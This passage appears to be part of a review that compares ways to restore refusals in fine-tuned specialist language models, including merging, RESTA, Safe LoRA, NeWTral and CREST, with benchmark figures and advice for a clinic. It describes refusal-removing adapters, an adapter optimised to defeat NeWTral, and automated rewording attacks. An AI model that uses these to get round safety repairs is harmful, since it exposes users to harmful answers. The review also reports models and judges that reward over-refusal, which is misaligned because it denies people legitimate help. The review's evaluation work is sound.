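| OR-Bench | 27.0 | 50.1 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 80.3 |

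Yang and colleagues summarise each approach by its average relative gain over the original model across the three aims. On Llama, merging gained 15.0% and mixing 10.2%. On Mistral, merging gained 3.4% and mixing 1.5%. They conclude that merging balances the aims better.

The separate scores are less consistent across the two models. Mixing did better on helpfulness and SaladBench with Llama, while merging did better on both with Mistral. The better approach for honesty also differed between the models, and neither approach improved Mistral's honesty. OR-Bench was the only test where the same approach did better on both models, with merging ahead by 19 points on Llama and 5 on Mistral.

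OR-Bench also accounts for most of the overall gain on Llama. More than three-quarters of that gain comes from harmlessness, which is the average of the SaladBench and OR-Bench scores, and the SaladBench score fell. The merged model stopped refusing many harmless requests but became slightly less safe. The clinic may find that trade-off worthwhile, but the overall harmlessness score doesn't show it.

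The averages Yang and colleagues report for the Llama data mixture are too high. Its eight helpfulness scores average 60.1, not 60.4, and its two harmlessness scores average 71.1, not 73.2. Correcting these averages would increase merging's lead. But that lead depends heavily on the merging method. A plain average of the five models gained only 7.4% on Llama and nothing on Mistral, less than the best data mixture in both cases.

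### Patching a finished specialist

Safety patching restores a finished model's refusals by changing its weights without retraining it. Two methods from 2024 do this. RESTA subtracts the weight changes found in a model that was deliberately made unsafe. Safe LoRA projects the adapter's updates onto the directions that alignment training changed, which removes the parts of the updates outside those directions.

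Djuhera and colleagues tested RESTA and Safe LoRA on the adapters they had trained on GSM8K. On Qwen2.5, RESTA lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 56.3%, removing nearly everything the adapter had learned, but lowered the harmful-response rate only from 22.1% to 18.3%. Safe LoRA preserved accuracy (78.1%) but lowered the harmful-response rate only to 19.4%. On Llama 3.1, RESTA reduced the harmful-response rate from 28.3% to 11.9% but lowered accuracy by four points, while Safe LoRA reduced the rate to 15.1% and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

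Safe LoRA assumes that the same directions matter for every specialist. Arazzi and colleagues tested this assumption with pairs of adapters for Qwen2.5 7B in eight domains. They trained both adapters in each pair on the same domain data but added safety examples for only one. The difference between the two is the correction that would make the domain-only adapter safe. Corrections for different domains were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, so a correction that makes a medical adapter safe would do little to make a legal one safe. However, some of the difference between two separately trained adapters is random, which lowers the cosine, so the corrections may be more similar than they appear.

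### Translating an adapter's weights

Arazzi and colleagues' alternative, NeWTral, is a set of neural networks that take an adapter's weights as input and produce a version with refusals. A publisher trains it once for each base model:

1. Collect datasets in several domains. For each, train one adapter on the domain data alone and another on the same data with safety examples added.
2. Train two translators to turn the weights of the unsafe adapter into those of the safe one. The cautious translator makes small changes, and the aggressive one makes large changes.
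3. Train a router that looks at simple statistics of each matrix, such as its average and size, and decides how to mix the two translations.

A user then runs a downloaded adapter through the finished system, without any domain or safety data. If the router gives the aggressive translator a weight of 0.2 for a matrix, the new matrix is 80% the cautious version and 20% the aggressive one. Processing each adapter took about nine minutes on Qwen2.5 7B.

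The mixing is necessary because neither translator is good enough alone. Across seven models, the aggressive translator lowered accuracy on ordinary domain questions by 23 points, largely because the adapters refused too much. It moved adapters for different domains to nearly the same point, which removed much of their specialisation. The cautious translator preserved the adapters' skills, but they still gave many harmful answers. Mixing the two reduced the average harmful-response rate from about 70% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Adapters trained with safety examples from the start lost 2.8 points, but with only 160 domain questions, a one-point difference means little.

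The translators in that test had been trained on the same domains, although the adapters were new. When the team left a domain out of the translators' training, the harmful-response rate in that domain, measured with Llama Guard, was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher, so the method doesn't depend on training them on that domain.

NeWTral was much less effective on other people's adapters. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 from the Hugging Face Hub, including some intended to remove refusals. On 1,000 harmful requests, NeWTral reduced the share of coherent harmful answers from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two became worse. In total, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe, but 61 went from safe to harmful.

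One reason is that each translator only fits matrices of a particular shape. The team trained theirs on rank-32 adapters, and an adapter of any other rank passes through unchanged unless the user converts it first. Also, five of the 14 adapters were made for instruction-tuned models but tested on raw ones. The translators were trained for raw models, so a clinic using a chat model would need someone to train and publish a new set.

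NeWTral also offers no protection against a publisher who has a copy of it, because the publisher can optimise an adapter so that translation returns it to its unsafe form. In a test, an adapter optimised this way answered 85% of harmful requests after translation, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the optimisation.

### Steering a specialist while it writes

An aligned model can also guide a specialist during generation, as in proxy-tuning, but mixing the models' next-token probabilities can make the specialist less accurate. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) used Qwen3 8B to guide Mathstral 7B, a mathematics specialist, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. The specialist would have stopped after giving its answer, but the guide made further text more likely. In 61.3% of the outputs, the correct answer appeared but was followed by another.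 With three other guides, accuracy stayed around 76%, and the team found no reliable way to predict which guide would cause this problem.

Their own method, CREST, leaves the probabilities alone and changes the specialist's hidden states instead. The two models can come from different families. The user first runs 100 prompts, half of them unsafe, through both models and fits a matrix that converts the guide's hidden states into the specialist's. The user also finds the direction that best separates the specialist's hidden states when it begins a safe answer from those when it begins an unsafe one. For each query, CREST then works as follows:

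1. The specialist writes the first few tokens of its answer.
2. If the hidden state at that point looks safe, the specialist continues alone.
3. Otherwise, the guide processes the query with a safety instruction in front, and separately processes the specialist's opening. The difference between its two hidden states gives a direction from the unsafe answer towards a safe one.
4. CREST converts this direction for the specialist and adds it to the hidden states of one layer for the next 50 tokens. After that, the specialist continues alone.

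The conversion matrix is fitted to only 100 prompts. A hidden state in these models contains thousands of numbers, so many different matrices fit that data equally well, and the one chosen may work poorly for queries unlike those prompts.

With Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct as the guide, CREST reduced the share of insecure programs written by a Qwen code specialist from 18% to 14%. That is about 14 fewer programs out of 351, so chance could explain part of the improvement. Mathstral's score on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that are easy to confuse, rose from 92% to 96%, but it was 91% with Gemma 2 9B as the guide, so the choice of guide matters. Google's medical model MedGemma refused 99% of unsafe medical requests with and without CREST.

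CREST increased the time per query by about 30%, while blending the probabilities made generation 2.8 times slower. CREST changed scores on mathematics, code and medical questions by one point at most. However, the code specialist scored 22.8% on HumanEval before any steering, which is very low for such a model and suggests a problem with the set-up. Because the model already failed most of the problems, the test couldn't show much damage from steering. Stronger steering clearly did harm. Lowering the threshold for intervening reduced the share of insecure programs to 10%, but it also reduced the HumanEval score to 5%.

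### How far to trust the results

Automatic judges' scores depend heavily on how a reply begins. Gan and colleagues removed the first few words of each medical reply before the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored it. CREST's score fell from 99% to 96%, and 24 replies changed to "unsafe" relative to the original model's. In 17 of these, the only problem was that the cut had removed an opening such as "As a medical assistant, I can't". The judge also gave opposite labels to two full replies with identical openings. Differences of three or four points between methods, as in some of the tests above, could come from the judge alone.

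The same medical test rewards over-refusal. In one question, a person with muscle twitches asks whether to worry about a neurological problem. CREST's answer explained that twitches are often harmless and recommended seeing a professional, but the judge marked it as unsafe. A clinic that chose its model by this score would favour one that refuses to answer such questions. Of the studies in this section, only the one by Yang and colleagues reports over-refusal as a separate score. Arazzi and colleagues checked that translated adapters answered ordinary questions about as often as the originals, about 80% of the time. SafeMERGE's main results include no such check.

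Most of the models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters. Arazzi and colleagues also tested larger ones, and NeWTral did worse on them in two of the three families. The harmful-response rate after translation was about 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 21% for the 70B version. For Qwen2.5, it was 17% for the 7B version and 23% for the 72B version. Large models may therefore do worse than results from small ones suggest.

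Most tests also use a fixed list of direct requests. When an automated attacker kept rewording its requests to try to make the model comply, the harmful-response rate for NeWTral's adapters was 28%, as measured with Llama Guard, compared with 12% for direct requests. Gan and colleagues did not test CREST against such attacks.

Every method here copies alignment from a reference. SafeMERGE uses an aligned base and a safe adapter, AlignMerge and LED-Merging use an aligned model, NeWTral uses examples of safe adapters, and CREST uses a guide. If the reference refuses too much, has gaps in its refusals or was never tested in Portuguese, the repaired model will probably have the same faults. A user who downloads a translator or a safe adapter from a stranger has to trust that person as much as the maker of the specialist.

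### Checks before using the model

The clinic should first confirm which base model each component came from, including the version and whether it was raw or instruction-tuned, because repairs depend on the base as much as merges do. SafeMERGE needs an aligned version of that base to compare with, and a NeWTral translator works for only one base.

It should then test every component alone, including the aligned reference, on the same three sets of prompts: some of its forty conversations, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. A component that does badly is easiest to identify at this stage, and leaving it out is more reliable than repairing it. It should also test the aligned base without any additions, because the finished system is only worth using if it improves on that base.

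The most important test is of the assembled model as it will run, with any repair in place. The clinic should use prompts that weren't used to choose the settings. It should also compare individual answers before and after a repair, because the average can improve even when the model answers some requests it used to refuse. Reading a sample by hand would catch some of the judge's mistakes.

With forty conversations, the clinic could notice a large loss of skill after a repair, but not a loss of one or two points.
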